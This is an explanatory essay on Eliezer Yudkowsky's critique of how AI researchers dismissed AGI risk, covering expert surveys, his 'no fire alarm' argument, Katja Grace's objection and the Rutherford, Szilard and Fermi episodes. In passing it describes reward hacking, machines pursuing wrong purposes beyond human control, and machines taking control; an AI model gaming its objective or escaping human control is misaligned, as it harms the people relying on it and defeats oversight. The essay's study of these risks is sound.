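# Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique of how AI researchers treated the risk from artificial general intelligence

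## Why most AI researchers set superintelligence aside before 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI theorist who has argued since the early 2000s that machines smarter than people could wipe humanity out, and that the researchers building AI have not taken the danger seriously. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute first aimed to build safe advanced AI itself, as Burden and colleagues recount in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023). It turned only later to the dangers of anyone building such AI.

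Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book of that name. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky fears that AGI will lead to superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, and that humanity will not survive the result.

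Yudkowsky's complaint about AI researchers is separate from his fear of AGI, and a person can accept either one without the other. In an October 2017 essay on why no "fire alarm" for AGI will ever sound, he argued that the researchers who called AGI distant had no model of future progress at all and were saying what their audience wanted to hear. Judging this complaint means looking at what the researchers said and what reasons they gave.

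### The case for leaving it alone

The closest thing to an official position came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni. One subgroup discussed the "intelligence explosion", the idea that computers might one day design computers smarter than themselves, which would then design even smarter ones. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall skepticism about this and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and to shift attention to shorter-term challenges.

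Members of the panel saw value in more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some asked for a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion to help estimate how likely one was. But Horvitz and Selman gave almost no grounds for the panel's skepticism. They mentioned a "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but did not explain it. The closest they came was a remark that AI researchers found their own progress somewhat disappointing.

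Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known line in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* (2015), saying that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He repeated a shorter version purely as a joke, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016), but in the original interview he gave an argument. He said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms from the ones anyone had. He pointed to machine translation, where systems trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He also said that the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years off and that he did not know how to work on it productively.

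Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that a malevolent AI would need intentions of its own and an understanding of human goals good enough to outwit people. He wrote that deep learning, the method behind the recent advances, could label a picture of a cat without any grasp of what a cat is. The Roomba, which he thought had perhaps as much volition as any robot in the world, could not tell a person from a chair. He also argued that faster computers would not close the gap. Winged machines had flown for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as a bird does, and mathematical understanding of the stall made the difference. He expected the necessary work on AI to take centuries. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (2015), he added that the word "intelligence"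 covers many different abilities, which makes it risky to predict a date for "human-level" AI.

AI funding had collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after researchers delivered much less than they had promised. The field calls these periods "AI winters", and researchers who had lived through one had good reason to distrust excited claims about AI, whether hopeful or fearful. Brooks could also cite data from Yudkowsky's own institute. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, and there was a strong tendency to put the date 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. This is a good argument against anyone who says that AGI is twenty years away, but it applies equally to Brooks's own claim, in the same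 essay, that AGI is centuries away.

Safety engineers normally begin with a design, such as a reactor or an aircraft, and ask how it can fail. If AGI needs algorithms that nobody has invented, anyone working on its safety has to guess at the design first, and a wrong guess may waste the work. This is the stronger argument for setting superintelligence aside, and it does not depend on when AGI might arrive. The early history of Yudkowsky's institute gives it some support. In the early 2000s he and his colleagues produced a theory of general intelligence and began a new programming language, Flare, for building it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) says that little of clear use to AI development has come of that work, though Garfinkel admits to not having read all of it properly. Burden and colleagues note that Yudkowsky himself regards most of what he wrote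 before 2002 as obsolete. Still, the argument shows only that some early work will fail, not that all of it must, and Ng, who said he did not know how to work on the problem, did not report having tried.

The last reason was that researchers thought other problems deserved more attention. Ng thought that the effect of automation on jobs was the bigger worry. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, responding in *The Singularity Is Far* to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, granted that superintelligent AI might exist in a century, but thought it less likely than people commonly supposed and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty or disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by a seventeen-member panel for the Stanford-based One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, made a stronger argument. The panel warned that if society met AI mainly with fear, the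 resulting missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground, and so impede the research that makes it safe.

That panel found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat to humankind", a modest claim in a report about life in North American cities up to 2030. In its overview, the panel went further and said that a race of superhuman robots was not "probably even possible". It reasoned that existing systems were specialised and that each had taken years of careful construction, but these facts about AI in 2016 gave no reason to think such robots impossible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later wrote that he was surprised AI researchers themselves would make such a claim, in a passage quoted in *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020). Brooks and Etzioni both sat on the Stanford panel, and five of its seventeen members had also sat on the AAAI panel, so the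 two verdicts are not fully independent.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

In 2016 Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked Fellows of the AAAI, established researchers honoured by the association, when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows replied (41% of those he asked). None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni counted anything beyond 25 years as past the foreseeable horizon. He published the figures in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline to the effect that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

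Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni's survey had asked about the timing of superintelligence, not whether it was a threat. Russell had answered the survey himself, choosing "more than 25 years", and Etzioni counted him among the unworried. Bostrom, whom Etzioni's article criticized, had written that his case did not depend on an imminent breakthrough. Dafoe and Russell wrote that by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also rejected his complaint that pessimists overlook the benefits of AI, arguing that an engineer who studies nuclear meltdowns is not overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity.

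The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) was plainly right on the logic, but it overstated its evidence about expert opinion. It cited Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. Only 29 of the hundred had replied. The survey does cast doubt on Ng's and Brooks's talk of "centuries", since the article reports that the respondents strongly expected machines to be able to do most human professions sometime this century.

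In a short, gracious reply, Etzioni apologised for one remark, said that he and his critics agreed on the need for data, and was willing to wait and see about the rest. He had conceded to the magazine Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of fifty or a hundred years. That put him close to Russell on the facts, but they still disagreed about whether a catastrophe fifty years away calls for work now.

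### Did the field dismiss the risk for decades?

For most of the twentieth century, researchers seldom discussed the risk from superintelligence, so few had occasion to dismiss it. Some leading figures did warn about it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines eventually to take control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described the problem of a machine that pursues the wrong purpose too effectively for anyone to stop it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good introduced the intelligence explosion, and added that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Dafoe and Russell also count Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, among those who raised the risk. Hardly anyone pursued these warnings. Vold and Harris observe in *How Does Artificial Intelligence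 Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021) that academics wrote little about the subject for many years.

Researchers' silence is hard to interpret, since it may reflect a considered judgement, a fear of looking foolish, or nothing at all. Open disagreement grew from about the time of the AAAI panel and became louder after 2014, when Bostrom's book and warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk reached the newspapers. Most of it was argument of uneven quality, but some was ridicule. Brooks told his readers to "relax" and "chill", and called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering". Etzioni apologised for quoting an unnamed AAAI Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. As late as October 2017, Brooks listed hostile AI with values unlike ours among the things that are "not going to happen", in an essay that Boing Boing excerpted in *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits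 make when they predict the future of AI* (2017).

By then many of his colleagues had changed their minds. Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz, described the change about five years later in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?*. He recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and the panel had found them alarmist. Sentiment had since shifted among "a good fraction" of researchers, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. Selman added that the field had not predicted this advance and that many researchers had given up on the neural networks that produced it, which is awkward for confident forecasters of any kind.

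Some people in industry also dissented. Demis Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company DeepMind to Google. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described research problems related to accidents in machine-learning systems. These included reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, and supervising a system whose work people cannot fully check. The paper directly answered Ng's point about productive work by mostly setting superintelligence aside and starting from systems like the ones researchers already had.

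*AI Researchers On AI Risk*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, goes further and claims that leading researchers had raised the issue from the beginning. Its list of names is useful, but researchers could qualify for it by expecting a near-term singularity, even if they didn't fear one. Still, the charge that the field dismissed the risk for decades is somewhat overstated. The field neglected the risk for about half a century and publicly argued against it for roughly ten years, with well-known exceptions throughout.

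### Yudkowsky's own record

Researchers who did come across Yudkowsky had reason to be cautious. He has no university degree, and he published mostly without peer review, on his institute's website, mailing lists and blogs. Some of his forecasts had also failed.

In a 1999 essay that Garfinkel quotes at length, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, would *arrive* "no later than 2010". He called its deliberate misuse a virtual certainty and thought that civilisation must end in either superintelligence or extinction, perhaps after several rounds of war and recovery. He put no date on extinction. Critics often say he predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, which is wrong about the date but roughly right about his outlook. His mailing-list posts from January of that year are no more optimistic. In *Re: Major Technologies* (1999),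 the first uses of nanotechnology are "entirely destructive" and somebody reduces the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of runaway machines. In *Major Technologies* (1999), posted the same day, he expected a "major storm" within fifteen years unless AI came first. Two years later, he wrote in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the target date for a smarter-than-human machine, with 2005 preferable, but he said he was describing how to change the future, not projecting it, so missing the target does not make it a failed forecast. A 2001 statement quoted by Garfinkel is harder to excuse. It predicted that the institute's AI would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team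 with a few deep insights creating a self-improving AI in a basement. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Garfinkel thinks fits Hanson's side better, although Hanson also bet on the wrong kind of AI.

Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who himself takes the risk seriously, concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other clever person who has thought about AI for a long time. He acknowledged that he had deliberately chosen failed predictions, that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he finished the nanotechnology essay, and that a full survey of Yudkowsky's predictions would make his record look better. He still thought the old example was revealing because in both it and the later belief, Yudkowsky expected a new technology to bring near-certain doom soon.

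The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the replies that this scoring method rewards people who never say anything bold. He argued that Yudkowsky had found important questions before almost anyone else, and that readers could discount his confidence and still learn from his view of the problem. Rohin Shah, also an AI researcher, answered that the confidence matters when deciding how to allocate money. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone is valuable only if AI does not kill everyone first, so a 99.99% chance of doom from AI reduces the value of that work by a factor of 10,000, while any chance under 50% reduces it by a factor of less than two. Garfinkel later wrote, in reflections on the discussion, that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

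Yudkowsky's forecasting record explains little about why researchers set superintelligence aside between 2009 and 2017. Neither Ng nor Brooks mentioned his forecasts when giving his reasons. A poor record is also a reason to doubt a forecaster's word, but it doesn't refute his argument. Wiener and Good had made the central points of Yudkowsky's argument before he was born. The encyclopaedia article *Technological singularity* records that Good also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before 2000. He was wrong about the date, but that didn't make his question about how to control such a machine any easier to answer.

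## Yudkowsky's argument that there will be no fire alarm

Many researchers who thought AGI was distant agreed that someone would eventually have to deal with its risks. Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", which MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) recommended, argues against leaving this work for later. People who put off work on alignment until AGI is closer are counting on some future event to make it clear to everyone that the time has come. Yudkowsky argued that no such event will happen before AGI itself.

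### The smoke-filled room

He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending to be calm. When real students sat in groups of three, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups, even when the smoke was making them cough. If each student had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke regardless of what the others did, at least one student in a group of three would report it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³).

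Yudkowsky attributed this to pluralistic ignorance, a state in which people hide their worry because the others, who are also hiding theirs, look calm. He thought that smoke seeping under a door tells people more about whether there is a fire than an alarm does, and he couldn't remember an alarm that had turned out to be real. People leave anyway because the alarm creates common knowledge, something everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on, so nobody will look foolish for walking out. He therefore used "fire alarm" to mean a signal that makes it common knowledge that action is due and socially safe. He allowed that there might be plenty of other evidence that AGI is approaching.

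Later research supports the bystander effect. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people help less when others are present, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations. In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, described in The Psychologist, a man turned violent towards a woman. When he was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, against 6% of those with company. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, a review of the replications, call the effect robust but stress that it depends on who the bystanders are and whether they feel they belong to the same group. These limits do little to undermine Yudkowsky's argument, because the effect weakens when the danger is obvious and he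 expects the danger from AI to remain open to dispute.

The evidence for his explanation is weaker than the evidence for the finding. In her essay "Beyond fire alarms", Katja Grace (2021), who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, notes that the students who stayed put did not say they were afraid of looking silly. They said they had decided it wasn't a fire, and suggested steam, air-conditioning vapour and, in two cases, a truth gas. In another of Darley and Latané's experiments, people who overheard a seizure were slower to help if they thought others could hear it too, although none of the others could see how they reacted. In an older post, *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky himself had given a second cause, that everyone hopes someone else will go first, and an alarm does not change that.

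Real alarms also work less well than the essay assumes, and people who hear one are still strongly influenced by what others do. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) set off a fire alarm while people were doing a dull matching task, half of them in a laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. Of the 50 people who were alone, 26 left. Of the 50 beside someone who ignored the alarm, 9 left, and of the 50 beside someone who walked out, 38 left.

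### Five arguments against waiting

Yudkowsky then gave five reasons not to put off work on alignment. One, borrowed from Stuart Russell, was that if astronomers spotted a spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. He argued that anyone who sincerely believed nothing could be done yet would be alarmed at being unable to act, and would have a timetable of what to start and when. He proposed that people spend two hours by the clock looking for useful work before announcing that there is none. The spaceship comparison assumes that everyone knows the aliens are coming, whereas some researchers doubted that AGI would arrive. It does apply to the three-quarters of the Fellows in Etzioni's survey who expected superintelligence at some date.

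He also cited Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, who, he said, each thought their own achievement remote or impossible two or three years before accomplishing it. He argued that people say "fifty years away" when they can't see how to do something, and that not seeing how feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

Yudkowsky also argued that a breakthrough comes when the best-informed people are ready for it, while most researchers judge how far away it is by what they themselves know. A person with average knowledge will always see more missing pieces than the leading project does. This is a good point about the average researcher, but many of the people Yudkowsky criticized were close to the front of the field. He was answering articles by the heads of AI laboratories, many of them at companies, as Ng's had been at Baidu.

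His argument about tools fits them better. He asked on Twitter how long it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything that the whole field could once do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five years. Laboratory heads who stress how painful it is to get anything working are describing this year's tools. Their work stays painful because companies don't pay such people to do what has become easy. Still, the five-year figure measures only how fast possible things become easy. Yudkowsky had no figure for how fast impossible things become possible, which matters more for AGI.

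### Forecasts without models

The last and bluntest of Yudkowsky's five arguments was that most forecasters had no model, whether they called AGI near or far. He described a conference where a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the floor, he asked them for the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, the panel gave two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the machine has to work out what "it" refers to. Guessing gets half of them right, and the best systems were then scoring 50 to 60%.

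Yudkowsky reported that within months a new system reached about 70% on one set of schemas. The prediction still held. By his reckoning, the two years ran out around the end of 2018, and in February 2019 OpenAI's language model GPT-2 was still at about 71% on the standard set. Another language model passed 90% that July, about half a year after the deadline.

Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel had been saying what its audience wanted to hear. But the panellists may just have found the question hard, because he had asked for the *least* impressive impossible thing. A person can be unsure of the exact limit of what the field can do while being quite sure about things far beyond it, and the panellists could safely have answered "AGI". Demis Hassabis was also in the room, and Yudkowsky joked that nobody wanted to name something DeepMind would then go and do. The silence is some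 evidence that the panellists had no detailed model, but it doesn't show that they had no reasons for their views.

Yudkowsky's other evidence was a 2016 survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The survey had answers from 352 researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences, 21% of those contacted. It asked most of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years. It asked the rest when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance within 122 years. (Yudkowsky's figures are 44 and 121.) Occupations consist of tasks, so the two answers should have been close. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of gap appears when people have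 to estimate something they can't and have a sense of which answer is respectable.

The order of the questions may explain much of the gap. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the question about all occupations came at the end of a series about particular ones, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. Respondents put the automation of AI research between 80 and 124 years away, depending on where they had studied. After giving that answer, they could not consistently say that all occupations would be automated in 45 years. This explanation would clear respondents of merely saying what sounded respectable, but it does not make their forecasts look any better. A machine that beats people at every task also beats them at AI research, so people with a settled view would have given much the same date whichever way the question was asked.

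The survey also counts against part of Yudkowsky's account. The respondents, 82% of them academics, gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task within nine years, so they were hardly confident that AGI was far away. The people who wrote articles and sat on panels showed more of the overconfidence he criticized.

The respondents also acknowledged the danger. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that such machines would turn out "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and another 10% that they would be bad on balance. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks, and 12% wanted less. Grace and colleagues also showed them part of Russell's argument about the dangers of highly advanced AI. Seventy per cent thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought working on that problem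 now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, which is very nearly the attitude Yudkowsky was attacking.

### Why no sign would be enough

Yudkowsky argued that any particular advance in AI will leave room for dispute. Nobody knows in advance which tasks need real intelligence, so the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be those that turn out to be solvable with a simple trick. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, more seriously because its methods were more general. But he admitted he did not know whether it meant AGI would arrive within ten years, and anyone could argue that Go had been easy too.

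He then listed three things that leading researchers had, in effect, said would convince them that AGI was near. The first was seeing how to build it with their current tools, but his argument about knowledge implies that most of them will not see this until somebody has done it. The second was their own work no longer feeling hard, which will never happen. The third was an AI seeming really smart to them in conversation, in ways that they could not explain by its engineering. Yudkowsky thought that such an AI would already be AGI. This is the weakest step in the argument, since chatbots that talk impressively appeared in 2022 and few people took the first of them for AGI.

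Yudkowsky expected even a fairly clear sign to do little good. He cites what he calls the law of continued failure, which holds that an institution that fails badly now will not respond well to the next warning. His example is a country that secures all its bank accounts with nine-digit numbers stored as plain text. A leak of a hundred million of these numbers won't make the country competent, because a competent country would never have used such a system. Likewise, in his analogy between AGI and an alien arrival, a field that is unconcerned about aliens due in thirty years will not reason well when it hears that they may be due in five.

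He supported this law with experience from his institute's early days, but offered no data. People who had donated last year usually donated again, while people who had planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. So he advised anyone who meant to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing down the best scheme they could think of, and to publish it even if it was bad.

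### Grace's objection

Grace agreed with about half of the essay but doubted the half about alarms. She argued that literal fire alarms get people to leave by waking them, by making an unbearable noise, and, in schools and dormitories, by bringing in an authority who will be annoyed with anyone who stays, but seldom by creating common knowledge. Alarms also let nervous people cite something other than their own nerves as a reason to leave. In her view, these effects don't have to come all at once, and some already exist for AI. The 5% figure from her own survey is one example.

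Grace also denied that societies need an alarm before they act. Scientists worked out the threat to the ozone layer from a hypothesis that only a few people took seriously at first, and governments began banning the chemicals responsible after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. Worry about recombinant DNA began with a few biologists and led to a conference on safety rules, despite opposition that lasted to the end. In her view, concern normally grows this way, with one brave person making it less embarrassing for the next. The 38 people who followed a companion out of Kinateder and Warren's laboratory fit her account well. The ozone and DNA cases also count against the law of continued failure, at least if it is meant to hold without exception.

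She concluded that people should not rush into work on AI safety merely because no alarm will come. This is logically right, since the absence of an alarm doesn't show whether there is a fire, and evidence of one has to come from elsewhere. She also pointed out that people *build* fire alarms, and suggested choosing measurable thresholds in advance and getting authorities to agree on what should happen when AI crosses them.

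Yudkowsky predicted that people would propose fire alarms for AGI and that no two proposals would agree. Etzioni later named some warning signs, which he called "canaries". One reply, in the forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni*, was that these help only if plenty of time passes between the warning signs appearing and AGI arriving. As Yudkowsky predicted, the blog post *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* defines an alarm very differently, as whatever gets 90% of AI researchers to sound seriously worried.

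Grace's objection does not refute the essay's central prediction. She was agnostic about whether an alarm would come, and wrote in a footnote that she suspected coordinated action on AI would come too late. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who often disagrees with Yudkowsky, also doubted in an essay that there would be strong consensus before AI systems posed a meaningful annual risk of catastrophe.

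### Dice and trend lines

Yudkowsky and Grace disagree more sharply about what people will learn before AGI arrives. Yudkowsky expected its date to stay about as uncertain as it was in 2017 until very shortly before it arrived, while Grace expected the evidence to keep changing.

A 20-sided die shows how Yudkowsky could be right. Someone rolls it until a 1 comes up. The expected number of rolls, E, is one roll plus a 19-in-20 chance of starting over, so E = 1 + (19/20)E, which gives E = 20. Each roll is independent of the earlier ones, so after any number of failures the expected wait is still 20 rolls, even just before the 1 appears. The roller knows beforehand that the last forecast will be badly wrong but cannot improve it. Yet the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, in that the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur.

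So a scientist who says "fifty years" two years before a breakthrough may not have been mistaken, which somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's historical examples. But such an estimate is less reassuring than it sounds. If AGI has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year, the expected wait is fifty years, but the chance of AGI within ten years is 18%. The 2016 respondents, as a group, gave a forecast close to this pattern. Their median was 45 years, and a constant yearly chance with that median would imply a 13% chance in the first nine years. They gave 10%.

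AI progress resembles the die if the missing piece is an idea that could occur to somebody in any year, with no earlier sign that it was coming. If AGI depends instead on things that accumulate, such as computing power, data and many small improvements, then each year should shorten the wait. Researchers seem to have assumed something like this second view. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) reported a 2019 survey that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. If researchers had thought progress worked like the die, their forecast would have moved three years later.

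Nobody knows how likely AGI is to arrive in any given decade. In a 2017 MetaFilter thread, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one reader complained that AI had the opposite problem to the one Yudkowsky described, because it had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Each decade without AGI is some reason to think the chance per decade is lower. Yudkowsky accepted that people had been saying "fifty years" for sixty years, but he argued that they would still be saying it just before AGI arrived.

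Forecasters did have some models in 2017. Grace and colleagues argued that single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that long-run progress has been strikingly regular in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy, and in AI's scores in games and computer vision. But Ng and Brooks had argued from what existing systems could not do, and said little about how fast those systems were improving. The charge of "no models" was a harsh but roughly accurate description of the public argument.

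Yudkowsky's criticism is less fair now. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks how the best systems' scores rise over time. Forecasters can extend that trend to make predictions that could be proven wrong, which is what Yudkowsky wanted from the panel.

The 2016 survey's forecasts rested on the respondents' own judgement, and some were far off. The respondents expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, and it took fewer than ten. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, which did not happen. A measured trend does not depend on anyone's sense of how hard a task is. But to get a date for AGI from the index, a forecaster also has to know what score AGI would get, and nobody has a good model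 of that.

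## What the cases of Rutherford, Fermi and the Wrights show

Yudkowsky's claim that even leading experts fail to see a breakthrough coming rests on the history of two inventions, the nuclear reactor and the aeroplane. The philosopher Toby Ord tells the same stories in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, and Stuart Russell tells one of them. Michael Aird (2020) examined each case in *Failures in technology forecasting*. He agreed with most of what Ord and Yudkowsky concluded, but thought the history supported it less clearly than they implied.

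### Rutherford and Szilard

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. The next day *The Times* reported that he had dismissed hopes of getting useful power from atoms as "talking moonshine". He was discussing a new accelerator that fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit a lithium nucleus released more energy than it had carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the machine used far more energy than it produced. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, calls the remark perfectly reasonable in context and compares the method to running an engine on antimatter from CERN.

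Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring, read about the speech in London. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled thinking about it as he walked and finding the answer as he crossed Southampton Row. If an element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction, with one neutron leading to two, then four, then eight.

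Ord wrote that Szilard had the idea "the very next morning". Richard Rhodes, in *Chapter 1 Moonshine*, also dates it to 12 September, but the BBC's *A Point of View* puts it in early October, and Szilard gave no exact date. Aird objected that Rutherford's remark had provoked the idea, which makes the timing less of a coincidence. One commenter replied that this made matters worse, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to set off the discovery, and Aird partly agreed. The exact date matters little, because Szilard had only an idea in 1933 and the first reactor was still nine years away.

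Szilard did not know which element to use. He suspected beryllium, misled by an error in the published mass of helium. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Other physicists were unenthusiastic, and Patrick Blackett told him he might get money for such fantastic ideas in Russia but not in England. In December 1938 Szilard gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium in Berlin. This episode is better evidence for Yudkowsky than anything Rutherford said, because Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years and still abandoned them four years before the first one ran.

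A broader statement by Rutherford, which Szilard's editors reprint from a biography, is harder to defend. He said that people could not control atomic energy to any commercial value and were "not likely ever to be able to do so". That applied to every method, and a reactor generated electricity in 1951.

Rutherford may not have believed his own public forecast. The historian John Jenkin, whom the Backreaction post quotes, argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and was following "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a dreadful new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise describes him as afraid that the energy might be released before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. That fear does not prove that he hid his views. If Jenkin is right, though, Rutherford made no forecasting error, and the case is weak evidence about how well experts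 predict. It would still be a reason to distrust what they say in public, as Aird acknowledged, since readers of *The Times* could not tell a sincere forecast from a protective one.

### Fermi's ten per cent

When Szilard heard that uranium had been split, he saw that the fragments would have too many neutrons for their electric charge and must shed some. If they shed enough, a chain reaction was possible. He wanted to keep this from the Germans, so he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to speak to Enrico Fermi, who also worked there. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!"

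Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium would emit neutrons when it split, and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia. The story comes from Szilard's recollections, which he taped some twenty years later.

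Fermi's ten per cent was the chance that splitting uranium releases neutrons and so allows a chain reaction, not a forecast of when anyone would build a reactor or a bomb. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky restated it as "90% confidence" that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The arithmetic is fair, but the phrase suggests that Fermi considered the question settled. According to Szilard, Fermi had thought of the neutrons independently, had already talked about them at a private meeting in Washington, and had set up an experiment to look for them. When Fermi said "Nuts!", he may have been reacting to the secrecy as much as to the physics.

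Experiments superseded the estimate after about a month. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi also detected them in his own experiment.

Aird pointed out that Fermi may have been well calibrated, and the chain reaction may just have been the one case in ten that happened. Yudkowsky had argued the opposite in his 2013 post *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. He thought a chain reaction was the default projection from known physics, and that ruling one out would have required a new physical fact. He suspected that Fermi was playing the solemn doubter and would have said "one per cent" if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. Some readers objected that many nuclei can split without being able to sustain a chain reaction, and that uranium-235 is the only reasonably abundant natural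 isotope that can.

Both sides have a point. Szilard had a good physical argument that fission would release neutrons, and 10% looks too low for that. But a chain reaction also needed enough of those neutrons to split other nuclei, which was much less certain. The first design that he and Fermi tested, uranium in water, looked promising until a colleague, George Placzek, explained that the water would absorb too many neutrons. If Fermi meant the chance of a working reactor, 10% was defensible. But in Szilard's account, Fermi's doubt was about whether fission would release neutrons.

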